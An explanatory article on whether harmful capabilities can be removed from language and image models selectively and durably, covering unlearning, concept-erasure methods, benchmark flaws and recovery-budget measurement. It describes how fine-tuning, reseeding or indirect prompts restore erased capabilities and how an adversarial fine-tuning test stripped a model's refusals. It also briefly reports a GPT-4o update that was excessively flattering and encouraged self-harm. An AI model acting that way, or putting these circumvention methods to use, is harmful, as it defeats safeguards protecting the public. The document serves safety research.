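# Can one harmful capability be removed from a generative model selectively and durably?

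## What does it mean to remove one capability from a generative model?

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a very large collection of examples and uses them to produce text, images or other media. The collection covers much of what people have put online, so the model acquires abilities that its developers did not individually choose, including some they would rather it lacked. Removal is any attempt to make the model unable to do one specific thing, called the target, or to make it refuse to do it, while preserving its other abilities.

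The first motive came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts that since about 2016 researchers have looked for ways to take one person's data out of a trained model without paying to train a new one. With generative models, people also want to remove capabilities, such as an image model's ability to draw sexual scenes, imitate a real person's likeness or reproduce a copyrighted character like Spiderman. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For language models, the pressing targets are help with biological weapons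 and cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon. All of these targets are a small part of models that many people use for other things, so people want to remove them without damaging the rest.

### How the models learn

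Both main kinds of generative model are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes an error. The weights store whatever the model has learned, but nobody can look up a training example among them and delete it like a row in a database. Bogen and colleagues give this as the first reason why removal is harder than it sounds.

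A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train it on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. When a person types a prompt, the model extends it one token at a time.

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to undo damage. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the network, which receives the noisy picture and a caption, learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts the network's predictions step by step. Most systems also strengthen the influence of the prompt through classifier-free guidance, which *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes as a linear combination of two predictions, one made with the prompt and one without. In a common form:

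guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + ω · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here ε is the network's noise prediction, z the noisy picture in compressed form, c the prompt, ∅ an empty prompt and ω a number that sets how strongly the prompt affects the result. Words in the prompt steer the picture through the term in square brackets. A removal can block this effect for one word and leave the network's ability to draw the thing it names largely intact.

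Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, usually in much smaller steps than in pretraining. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and other people use it to adapt a model to legal drafting, a minority language or a style of drawing. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of hardware. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices and x its input, the layer computes

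y = Wx + BAx

as *BaLoRA* (2026) sets it out in slightly different notation. B and A are two thin matrices, and only they change. B starts at zero, so the adapter at first has no effect. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, thin matrices of width 8 cut the trainable numbers from about 16.8 million to about 65,500. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters and a third of the memory. Afterwards the user adds BA to W and has an ordinary model that costs no more to run. Changing somebody else's large model is therefore within reach of people who could never have built one.

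### Knowledge, skill and willingness

How a model responds to a question depends on its knowledge, skill and willingness, which can vary separately. Knowledge is information held in the weights, such as what happened on a given date. Skill is the ability to carry out a procedure on new material, such as summarising a document or finding a bug. Willingness is the tendency to use that knowledge or skill on request.

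Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates the difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of these models about subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The models often refused, deflected or stated falsehoods, but they occasionally gave correct, specific facts that they were very unlikely to have guessed. So the facts are in the weights, and the censorship training mostly changed whether the models state them.

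A developer who wanted only silence on the subject could stop there, or train the model a little more to refuse. To remove the knowledge, the developer would have to change whatever in the weights produces the occasional correct answer, and make sure that no other wording of the question brings it out. Even then, the model could still summarise, so a user could paste in a newspaper report from 1989 and ask for its main points. Removing that skill would also stop the model from summarising every other document. More generally, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a piece of knowledge is fairly local, while a capability arises from many pieces working together and is spread more widely through the weights.

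### Four points of intervention

Developers can act at four points in a model's life.

- Choosing the pretraining data changes what the model ever sees. Data filtering leaves out material about the target before training starts.
- Shaping pretraining changes how the weights absorb the data, for instance by steering what concerns the target into a part of the network that developers can later cut out.
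- Editing the finished model changes weights that already support the target. Concept erasure does this to image models and unlearning to language models, commonly with a forget set of examples that stand for the target and a retain set that stands for what should stay.
- Training the model to refuse, or safety fine-tuning, changes how it responds to harmful requests and leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

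Companies also put filters around a model to block dangerous prompts or outputs. Those change nothing in the weights.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for a stricter use of the word "unlearning". Given training data D and a precisely specified forget set F, unlearning must produce a model that is at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. A model that refuses every question about F fails this standard, because a model trained without F might well give a reasonable or partly correct answer.

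The definition is clear and probably the right one for privacy. It is less helpful for harmful capabilities, because no obvious F corresponds to "help with making bombs". Yoon and colleagues themselves point out that somebody has to decide whether the target is only step-by-step weapon instructions or also the broader chemistry. Retraining also does not guarantee the outcome people care about. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers left unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of the training data. The data still included personal photographs in which the character appears, and the model can still generate output resembling him.

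### Selective removal

A removal is selective if it lowers performance on the target and leaves both general ability and the target's neighbours intact. Neighbours are benign concepts or fields close to the target, such as general biology when the target is dangerous virology. Removal is most likely to damage these neighbours, and a test of general ability can easily miss that damage.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what the capability includes. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Deleting only the copyrighted images would miss pictures of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, while deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue would remove much more than Spiderman. The boundaries of a fact can also be unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that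 the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital. If it may, the model can infer the forgotten fact in one step, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) warns that models can often recover deleted facts in this way from related facts that remain.

A deeper worry is that dangerous abilities rest on ordinary ones. A model that writes good programs already has most of what it needs to write malicious ones. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild a deleted capability by recombining harmless knowledge, for example by working out a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They add that a model with no understanding of software vulnerabilities may fail to notice and avoid them in its own work, so removing that knowledge could make the model less safe. If this is right for a given capability, a developer must either leave the underlying knowledge in place and risk its recombination, or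 remove it and lose the harmless abilities that also depend on it. But the argument rests mostly on examples, and its force surely varies by capability, since far more depends on being able to program than on being able to draw one cartoon mouse.

### Durable removal and open weights

A removal is durable if it persists when other people train the released weights further. Durability matters less for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can screen requests, close accounts and repair mistakes. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and restored the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Durability still matters for such models because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service and someone might one day steal the weights.

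Developers lose those options when they release open weights, model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way and that, by their count, is downloaded over three million times a month. Users run such a model on their own machines, where they can delete any filter that came with it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies remain on private computers and turn up elsewhere. The best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months, according to an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises.

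Any lasting protection in an open-weight model has to be in the weights, which the new owner can change. Targeted fine-tuning uses data about the removed capability to try to restore it, while unrelated fine-tuning serves some ordinary purpose and might restore it by accident. Developers cannot treat unrelated fine-tuning as abuse, since adapting a model to new purposes is much of the reason for releasing its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release tests that include deliberate retraining for harm among its priorities for open models.

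Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so durability can only be a matter of degree. The useful measure is the recovery budget, meaning the fine-tuning steps, tokens or money needed to reach a stated level of performance on the target capability.

### Suppression and elimination

A capability may have a small recovery budget because it was suppressed rather than eliminated. Suppression hides a capability that the weights still support, while elimination removes that support. The model's outputs can look identical in both cases.

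The distinction owes much to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They asked what happens to an unwanted ability when developers fine-tune a model to stop using it. The training might delete the ability, amplify another ability that takes its place, or add a minimal transformation on top of the original. Nobody knows exactly which abilities a commercial language model has before fine-tuning, so Jain and colleagues used models whose abilities they knew. Some were networks whose weights they had compiled directly from a short program, and others were small models they trained on strings from an artificial grammar.

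In the main task, a model that could already count how often one letter occurs in a string was fine-tuned to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same number. A model could then get every answer right by counting the original letter and adding a constant, so it would appear to have a new ability while still using the old one.

Jain and colleagues call such an addition a "wrapper", and they generally found wrappers. Cutting out a few weights or neurons often brought back the old behaviour, and so did a little further training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, could still extract the old answers. These results fit their definition of a capability, under which a model has one if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answers, whatever the model finally outputs.

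These were toy models, although further experiments on language models trained on simple children's stories gave similar results. The fine-tuning moved the models in small steps towards a new task and was not designed to destroy any capability. The result is good evidence about what ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind, but it doesn't show whether a method built for elimination does better.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) observe that a diffusion model draws something coherent even when the prompt is a string of random letters. A model edited to remove dogs might therefore respond to a request for a dog with a landscape and still be able to draw dogs. They distinguish avoidance, in which the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, from destruction, in which the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept by any route.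 They expect destruction to withstand attacks better but do more harm to nearby concepts, which would make the more durable kind of removal less selective.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing methods for removing capabilities from language models mostly alter the last stage of the network, which turns internal representations into words, while the earlier layers keep the information. The paper derives a lower bound on how much information those layers keep, and the bound holds for any change to the last stage. It depends on the earlier layers, so it does not rule out removing the information by changing them.

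A capability can also be weakened without being fully deleted. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes this as weakening the model's internal representations. This goes further than keeping the model silent under normal prompting but falls short of true forgetting, which would have to hold even against someone with full access to the weights. The survey considers true forgetting in large language models an open problem. Solving it would not by itself make removal durable, because anyone with the weights could also teach the model the capability again.

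## How can anyone tell that a capability is gone and its neighbours are intact?

Researchers infer whether a capability is still there from the model's behaviour, because nobody can tell by reading its weights. They test how the model answers questions about the target, what it draws, how well it does in nearby fields, and how quickly it regains the target capability when trained further. Each of these measurements can make a removal look better or worse than it is.

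### Questions about dangerous knowledge

The usual test for biology is WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions that *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced along with sets on cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, because a public test of the material itself would spread it. The developers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two language models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public set is a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous facts. It is a weaker stand-in for the ability to use those facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering, notes that the test measures factual knowledge, while real misuse may also require skills such as operating software tools.

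A model that knows nothing about the subject should score 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. But on the test O'Brien and colleagues examined, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models shown only the options, without the question, chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. A model could therefore lose all its knowledge of the target and still appear to have kept much of it.

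They made two corrected versions of the test. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second never shows the options together. Instead, software computes the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer after the question, corrects for length, and takes the most probable candidate as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the original questions; the rest need the full list, for example because one option is "all of the above".

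The first repair changes the results considerably. An ordinary model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 52.8% on the full set and 43.2% on the 868 remaining questions. A model trained on strongly filtered data scored 39.9% and 34.7%. The filtered model's apparent knowledge falls from about 15 points above chance to 10, and the gap between the two models narrows from 13 points to 8.5. So the shortcuts add more to some scores than to others. Some of the discarded questions probably tested knowledge, since a model that knows biology can sometimes spot the only true statement among four without seeing the question.

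Even a perfect set of questions tests only the model's outputs. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* quantifies this limit. If a fact is encoded along one direction in the network's internal activity, and the last stage of the network responds to changes in that direction with strength ε, then the output carries an amount of information about the fact that is at most proportional to ε². Making the response ten times weaker lowers this maximum a hundredfold, but the internal activity can still hold as much information about the fact as before.

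Researchers can also use linear probes to check whether a model's internal activations still encode the knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that probes did only slightly better than chance on models treated with its unlearning method, and interprets this as a sign that the method does more than hide the knowledge. But it also states that the method does not prevent open models from relearning the material, so a near-chance probe result is poor evidence that the removal is durable.

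### Looking for a concept in pictures

To test whether a concept has been erased from an image model, researchers request it many times and count how often it appears. When there are thousands of pictures, they usually use another model to count. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses several models for this. It counts an artist's style as present if the style is among a classifier's ten most likely labels, but counts some objects only if they are the top label. For other objects, it uses a model that handles both images and text to answer a yes-or-no question about the picture.

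The standard tool for detecting nudity is NudeNet, which gives a confidence score to each exposed body part it finds. Researchers choose very different thresholds and sets of body parts to count. *Robust Concept Erasure* counts any exposed part above 0.45, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* sets the threshold at 0.8 because lower settings raise too many false alarms. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 and includes feet, armpits and bellies. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses 0.7 and only four anatomical categories. A picture of someone barefoot can therefore count as a failed removal in one paper and a success in another, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

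Detectors also flag harmless images and miss real cases. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images in which a stricter procedure found no recognisable nudity. Blur, armour and puppets can all cause such false positives. The stricter procedure itself missed 4 of the 19 real cases in the sample used to calibrate it. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on images chosen because the nudity was easy to recognise, and reports that it missed between 12% and 25% of them, depending on where the images came from.

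The choice of prompt matters as much as the detector. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts with prompts that described the concept without naming it. One model that no longer responded to "Van Gogh style" still painted in that style when asked for a starry night, and many of the other edited models also failed such tests. To limit false alarms, they count a concept as present only if an image-captioning model and a separate question-answering model both find it. They also check that the model fulfils the rest of the request. For example, a model that has had Elon Musk erased should still produce a photo of a person when asked for a photo of him.

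A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same prompt can give a different picture each time. Benchmarks often fix the noise with a number called a seed, so they can miss erased content that other seeds would bring back. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested nine removal methods on the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 200 prompts associated with nudity. For each method, they made one picture per prompt with the benchmark's seed, then tried 20 other seeds on each prompt that had passed. The erased content came back in up to 55% of the pictures, although nobody had altered the prompts or searched for harmful noise.

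The 55% rate is for Forget-Me-Not, which had removed very little. With the original seed, it failed on 152 of the 200 prompts, compared with 169 for the unprotected model, so the 55% is calculated from the roughly 48 prompts that passed. The rate ranged from 1% to 31% for the other eight methods and was 70% for the unprotected model.

One picture per prompt gave a fair estimate of the overall failure rate. ESD, another erasure method, failed in 14% of pictures with the fixed seed and 12.75% with 20 seeds. But one picture can't show that a particular prompt is safe. ESD had passed some prompts with the fixed seed, but 7% of new pictures from those prompts contained nudity. If every such prompt carried the same risk, a user who made 20 pictures from one of them would have about a three in four chance of seeing nudity at least once. The true figure is lower because prompts differ in risk, but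 the user needs no technical skill to make more pictures.

### Testing the neighbours

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, history and several sciences, is the usual test of what a language model has kept. Its average score barely changes when a model gets much worse at one subject. If all subjects count equally, a model that drops from 60% to chance in virology alone loses 0.6 percentage points overall.

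The unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark* lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up, but those in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the two targets, fell steeply. People who develop vaccines or defend networks would notice that loss immediately, though it barely shows in the average.

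O'Brien and colleagues therefore split the exam. They measure general ability on 53 non-biology subjects, and benign biology on the high-school and college biology questions. They leave virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these overlap with WMDP-Bio. This is understandable, since a lower virology score might reflect either successful removal or collateral damage, but it leaves the nearest benign field unmeasured. To measure that field, evaluators have to decide which virology questions a safe model should still answer, and score those separately.

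Image researchers face the same problem. They often have the edited model generate images from everyday captions, then score how well the images match the captions and how closely the images as a set resemble real photographs. Few of those captions concern any particular neighbour. Fuchi and Takagi multiply their four scores and take the fourth root, so one low score reduces the result more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.52, while their average is 0.70. But their two preservation scores cover concepts unrelated to the target, so they could miss damage to related ones. Researchers need to test related concepts directly, as the SEE benchmark does for image models.

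Komaei Koma and colleagues came closer by using harmless versions of their own prompts, such as "a person" in place of "a nude person". Of the nine existing methods they tested, SalUn let nudity return least often, in only 1% of the new pictures. But it also scored worst at matching the harmless prompts, with 0.200 against 0.247 for the unprotected model.

### The recovery budget

To test durability, researchers fine-tune the model and watch whether the target returns. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a definition that makes the recovery budget precise. Let L(t) be the model's expected loss on the attacker's data after t steps of fine-tuning. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the answers the attacker wants, so it falls as the capability returns. For a chosen threshold ε, the budget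 is

τ = the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε

and it is infinite if the loss never gets that low. The number applies to one attack, with its own data, training algorithm and step size. A claim of tamper resistance has to hold for the fastest attack among all those it is meant to cover.

Suppose three people fine-tune the same released model. The first uses data close to the target capability and a low learning rate. The second uses similar data but a higher learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step. The third uses the low rate and only loosely related data.

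| Steps | Loss: close data, low rate | Loss: close data, high rate | Loss: loosely related data, low rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 800 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

With a threshold of 2.0 and measurements only at these steps, the first person needs 200 steps, the second needs 100, and the third doesn't reach it in 800. With a threshold of 1.5, the first two need 800 and 200 steps. At 2.4, all three succeed, after 100, 50 and 400 steps. A developer who tried only the loosely related data, with a threshold of 2.0, could truthfully report that the removal withstood 800 steps of fine-tuning, although someone with better data and a higher learning rate would need only 100 to undo it.

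The threshold should also be tied to something people care about, such as the original model's test score. The loss on the attacker's own examples can fall because the model memorises them, so a good test also uses questions outside the fine-tuning data.

In practice, test results depend on when the tester stops. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four language models and fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples at three learning rates, for 3,375 steps, measuring the model at 21 points along the way. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. They conclude that a model's resistance to a given amount of fine-tuning is no evidence that it will resist more. They also note that Qi and colleagues overturned earlier findings about two defences by changing details such as the random seed, training schedule or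 data.

An attacker also wants a model that still works. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while the general ability score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. The fine-tuning had damaged the whole model, but someone who measured only harmfulness might mistake the later decline for resistance to the attack. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, searches for the most harmful attack settings that still preserve general ability.

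### OpenAI's worst-case test

A recovery budget is a relative measure, so it doesn't show how dangerous the recovered model would be or whether an attacker could download a better one. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to answer both questions directly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an expert attacker who had strong training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers.

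One round of training removed the model's refusals almost completely without reducing its general ability. Further training aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it practised on hacking puzzles. The team compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

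The training helped a good deal in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests but scored lower on the others, and it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. The cybersecurity training made little difference. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field, and that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests.

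The study also includes a rough check on one attempt at removal, in which OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. The model's biology scores were still similar to those of o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction. This is weak evidence about data filtering in general, because OpenAI reduced those datasets rather than leaving them out.

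Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overstated how much gpt-oss-120b added to the risk. Correcting this bias would strengthen the case for releasing it. Other gaps weaken that case. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried further pretraining on the filtered documents. The weights also remain available to people who will have better methods than OpenAI had in 2025. And because the study measured how far a well-funded attacker could get, it doesn't provide a recovery budget for an attacker with little money.

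Outsiders cannot check how close the model came to the danger level. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting 9. When METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the comparison with other available models. Each open model in a series could pass the comparison because it is only slightly more capable than the last, but these small increases could add up to a dangerous level of capability.

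## How is a concept erased from a trained image model?

Researchers developed most concept erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image model with three parts. A text encoder converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. A U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture and then expands it, predicts the noise. A decoder turns the finished compressed picture into pixels. Erasure methods change the U-Net or the text encoder, not the decoder.

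The prompt reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies a token's embedding by two weight matrices, W_k and W_v, to get a key and a value, and computes a query from each patch of the picture. It adds the token's value to patches whose queries match the token's key, so the key determines where a word takes effect and the value determines what it adds. The U-Net's other layers also help draw an object, whether or not the prompt names it.

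### Steering away from the concept

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), and many later methods borrow its formula. It needs only the concept's name and no example pictures. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. At each training step, the copy in training partly denoises a picture with the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the remaining noise twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt. ESD combines the two into the prediction that the other copy should learn to make:

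y = ε₀(z, ∅, t) − η · [ε₀(z, c, t) − ε₀(z, ∅, t)]

As in the guidance formula, z is the noisy picture and ∅ is the empty prompt. Here ε₀ is the frozen copy's noise prediction, c is the concept's name, t is the denoising step, and η is a positive number that sets the strength of the erasure. Training minimises ‖ε(z, c, t) − y‖², the squared distance between y and ε, the noise prediction of the copy being trained.

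The term in square brackets is what the name adds to the prediction. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this term, while ESD subtracts a multiple of it. Suppose that, for one number in the compressed picture, the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". With η = 1, y is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Training therefore has to move the "Van Gogh" prediction from 0.5 to −0.1, which is as far below the unprompted value as 0.5 is above it. If training achieves this and the unprompted prediction stays the same, strengthening the guidance pushes the picture further away from Van Gogh.

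The formula comes from an argument about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues start from a model that would draw a picture x with probability

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

where P₀(x) is the original model's probability of drawing x and P₀(c | x) is its implied probability that x shows the concept. With η = 1, a picture that scores 0.9 for Van Gogh becomes 90 times less likely relative to one that scores 0.01. Bayes' rule replaces P₀(c | x) with a ratio of two picture probabilities, one with the concept's name and one without. Noise predictions correspond to gradients of log-probabilities, so this ratio becomes the difference in square brackets. But the argument describes a model that seldom draws the concept at all, whereas the training imposes the formula only on predictions made with the concept's name.

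ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, and ESD-u changes the other weights of the U-Net. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed features of his style from other artists' pictures, while ESD-x took effect mainly when the prompt contained his name. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They also wrote that people with access to the weights could not circumvent the erasure. This claim is fair as a contrast with a safety filter, but it doesn't address what happens when users train the model further.

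### Choosing a replacement

ESD leaves open what the model should draw in place of the erased concept. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) have the developer name a replacement, called the anchor. This is usually a broader category, such as "painting" for Van Gogh or "cat" for Grumpy Cat, an animal famous on the internet. They generate 1,000 pictures from 200 prompts about the anchor, then write the concept to be erased into each prompt, so that "photo of a cat" becomes "photo of a Grumpy Cat". Given a noisy picture of a cat, the model learns to make the same prediction with the second prompt as with the first.

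Another version relabelled the pictures, pairing the prompt "Grumpy Cat" with pictures of other cats and continuing ordinary training. It took longer and did more harm to related concepts. Both versions also train the model on correctly labelled cats, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the anchor, "cat", which the model could otherwise lose too.

Kumari and colleagues tested changes to three sets of weights: the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, the target concept's embedding in the text encoder, and the whole U-Net. Changing only the embedding erased the concept when the prompt spelled it correctly, but a small misspelling could bring it back. Changing the cross-attention matrices was much more robust to misspellings.

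A close relative of the erased concept can be a better replacement than its general category. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) took a concept from each of five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and erased it with seven replacements: a synonym, two close relatives, the general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. An image classifier then checked 500 pictures of each concept in the test set. Synonyms left other concepts almost untouched but erased the target least well, as one would expect if "garbage truck" now produces a waste collection vehicle. Unrelated concepts damaged other concepts about as much as the empty prompt did. Close relatives, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck, preserved other concepts best while still erasing the target. Bui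 and colleagues suggest that such a replacement needs a smaller change to the weights.

Their own method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for the replacement during training. For a target c and a replacement r, the loss is

‖ε(z, c) − ε₀(z, r)‖² + λ · ‖ε(z, r) − ε₀(z, r)‖²

where ε₀ is again the original model, ε is the edited one and λ weighs the second term against the first. The first term gives the target the replacement's prediction, and the second keeps the replacement itself unchanged. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum small, while the search adjusts r to make it large. A synonym gives a small first term because the original model already treats the two phrases alike. An unrelated concept gives a small second term because erasing the target barely disturbs it. The search therefore favours close relatives, or blends of a few of them.

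This advice is harder to follow for a harmful target. The picture most similar to a sexually explicit one may be only slightly less explicit, and the developer might not want that either.

### Solving for the new weights directly

ESD and concept ablation make hundreds of small updates. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculates the new weights in less than a minute without any training. The developer supplies a list E of phrases to erase, each with a replacement r, and a list P of phrases to preserve. Let W₀ be an original key or value matrix and W its edited version. UCE minimises

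Σ_E ‖Wc − W₀r‖² + Σ_P ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

where c, r and p are the embeddings of the erased, replacement and preserved phrases. The erase terms give each unwanted phrase the key or value of its replacement, and the preserve terms hold the other phrases where they were. Because W enters only through squared errors, the minimum has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E W₀r cᵀ + Σ_P W₀p pᵀ) · (Σ_E c cᵀ + Σ_P p pᵀ)⁻¹

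The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings together cover every direction. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, describes an additional term in the objective that guarantees an inverse. UCE makes the same calculation for keys and values. The replacement for an artist's name is typically "art", and the replacement for "nudity" is an empty prompt.

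A toy example shows what the preserve terms do. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and the matrix produced one. The old matrix is (5, 0), the word to erase is (1, 0) and the word to preserve is (0.6, 0.8), so their outputs are 5 and 3. If the replacement's output is 1, the new matrix is (1, 3), which gives 1 for the erased word and still gives 3 for the preserved one. But the output for an unlisted word, (0.8, 0.6), falls from 4 to 2.6. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and real lists are long, but the output for an unlisted phrase can still change in this way.

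To test how far UCE scales, Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of some of 1,000 artists and put the rest on the preserve list. Pictures made from everyday captions stayed close to the original quality for up to 100 erasures. FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, rose from 14.5 in the original model to 15.1 after 100 erasures and 72.4 after 500. These scores are for ordinary pictures, so they don't measure how completely the 100 styles were erased.

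Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *MACE* that the words around the target also carry traces of it, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with the end-of-prompt marker's, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore starts with a closed-form edit that gives the surrounding words the keys and values they would have if the prompt contained, say, "sky" instead of "airplane".

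MACE then trains a separate low-rank adapter for each concept, using eight pictures of it that the image model generates. A second model marks the patches that show the concept, and training weakens the link between those patches and the concept's tokens. Most of this training is on later denoising steps. In the early steps, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker could still become anyone, so changing those steps could damage pictures of other people called Paul.

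A second closed-form calculation merges the adapters into one set of cross-attention matrices, so that each target phrase produces nearly the same output as it would with its own adapter. Lu and colleagues report that averaging the adapters made them interfere with one another. By merging them with this calculation instead, they erased up to 100 concepts at once.

### Choosing which weights to train

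*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) selects individual weights to retrain, instead of a type of layer. It first computes the gradient of the ordinary training loss on pictures of the target, which shows how strongly a small change in each weight would affect that loss. It then freezes the weights with small gradients and retrains the rest so that the model's prediction for the target's name matches its prediction for a different concept. A second loss term continues ordinary training on everything else.

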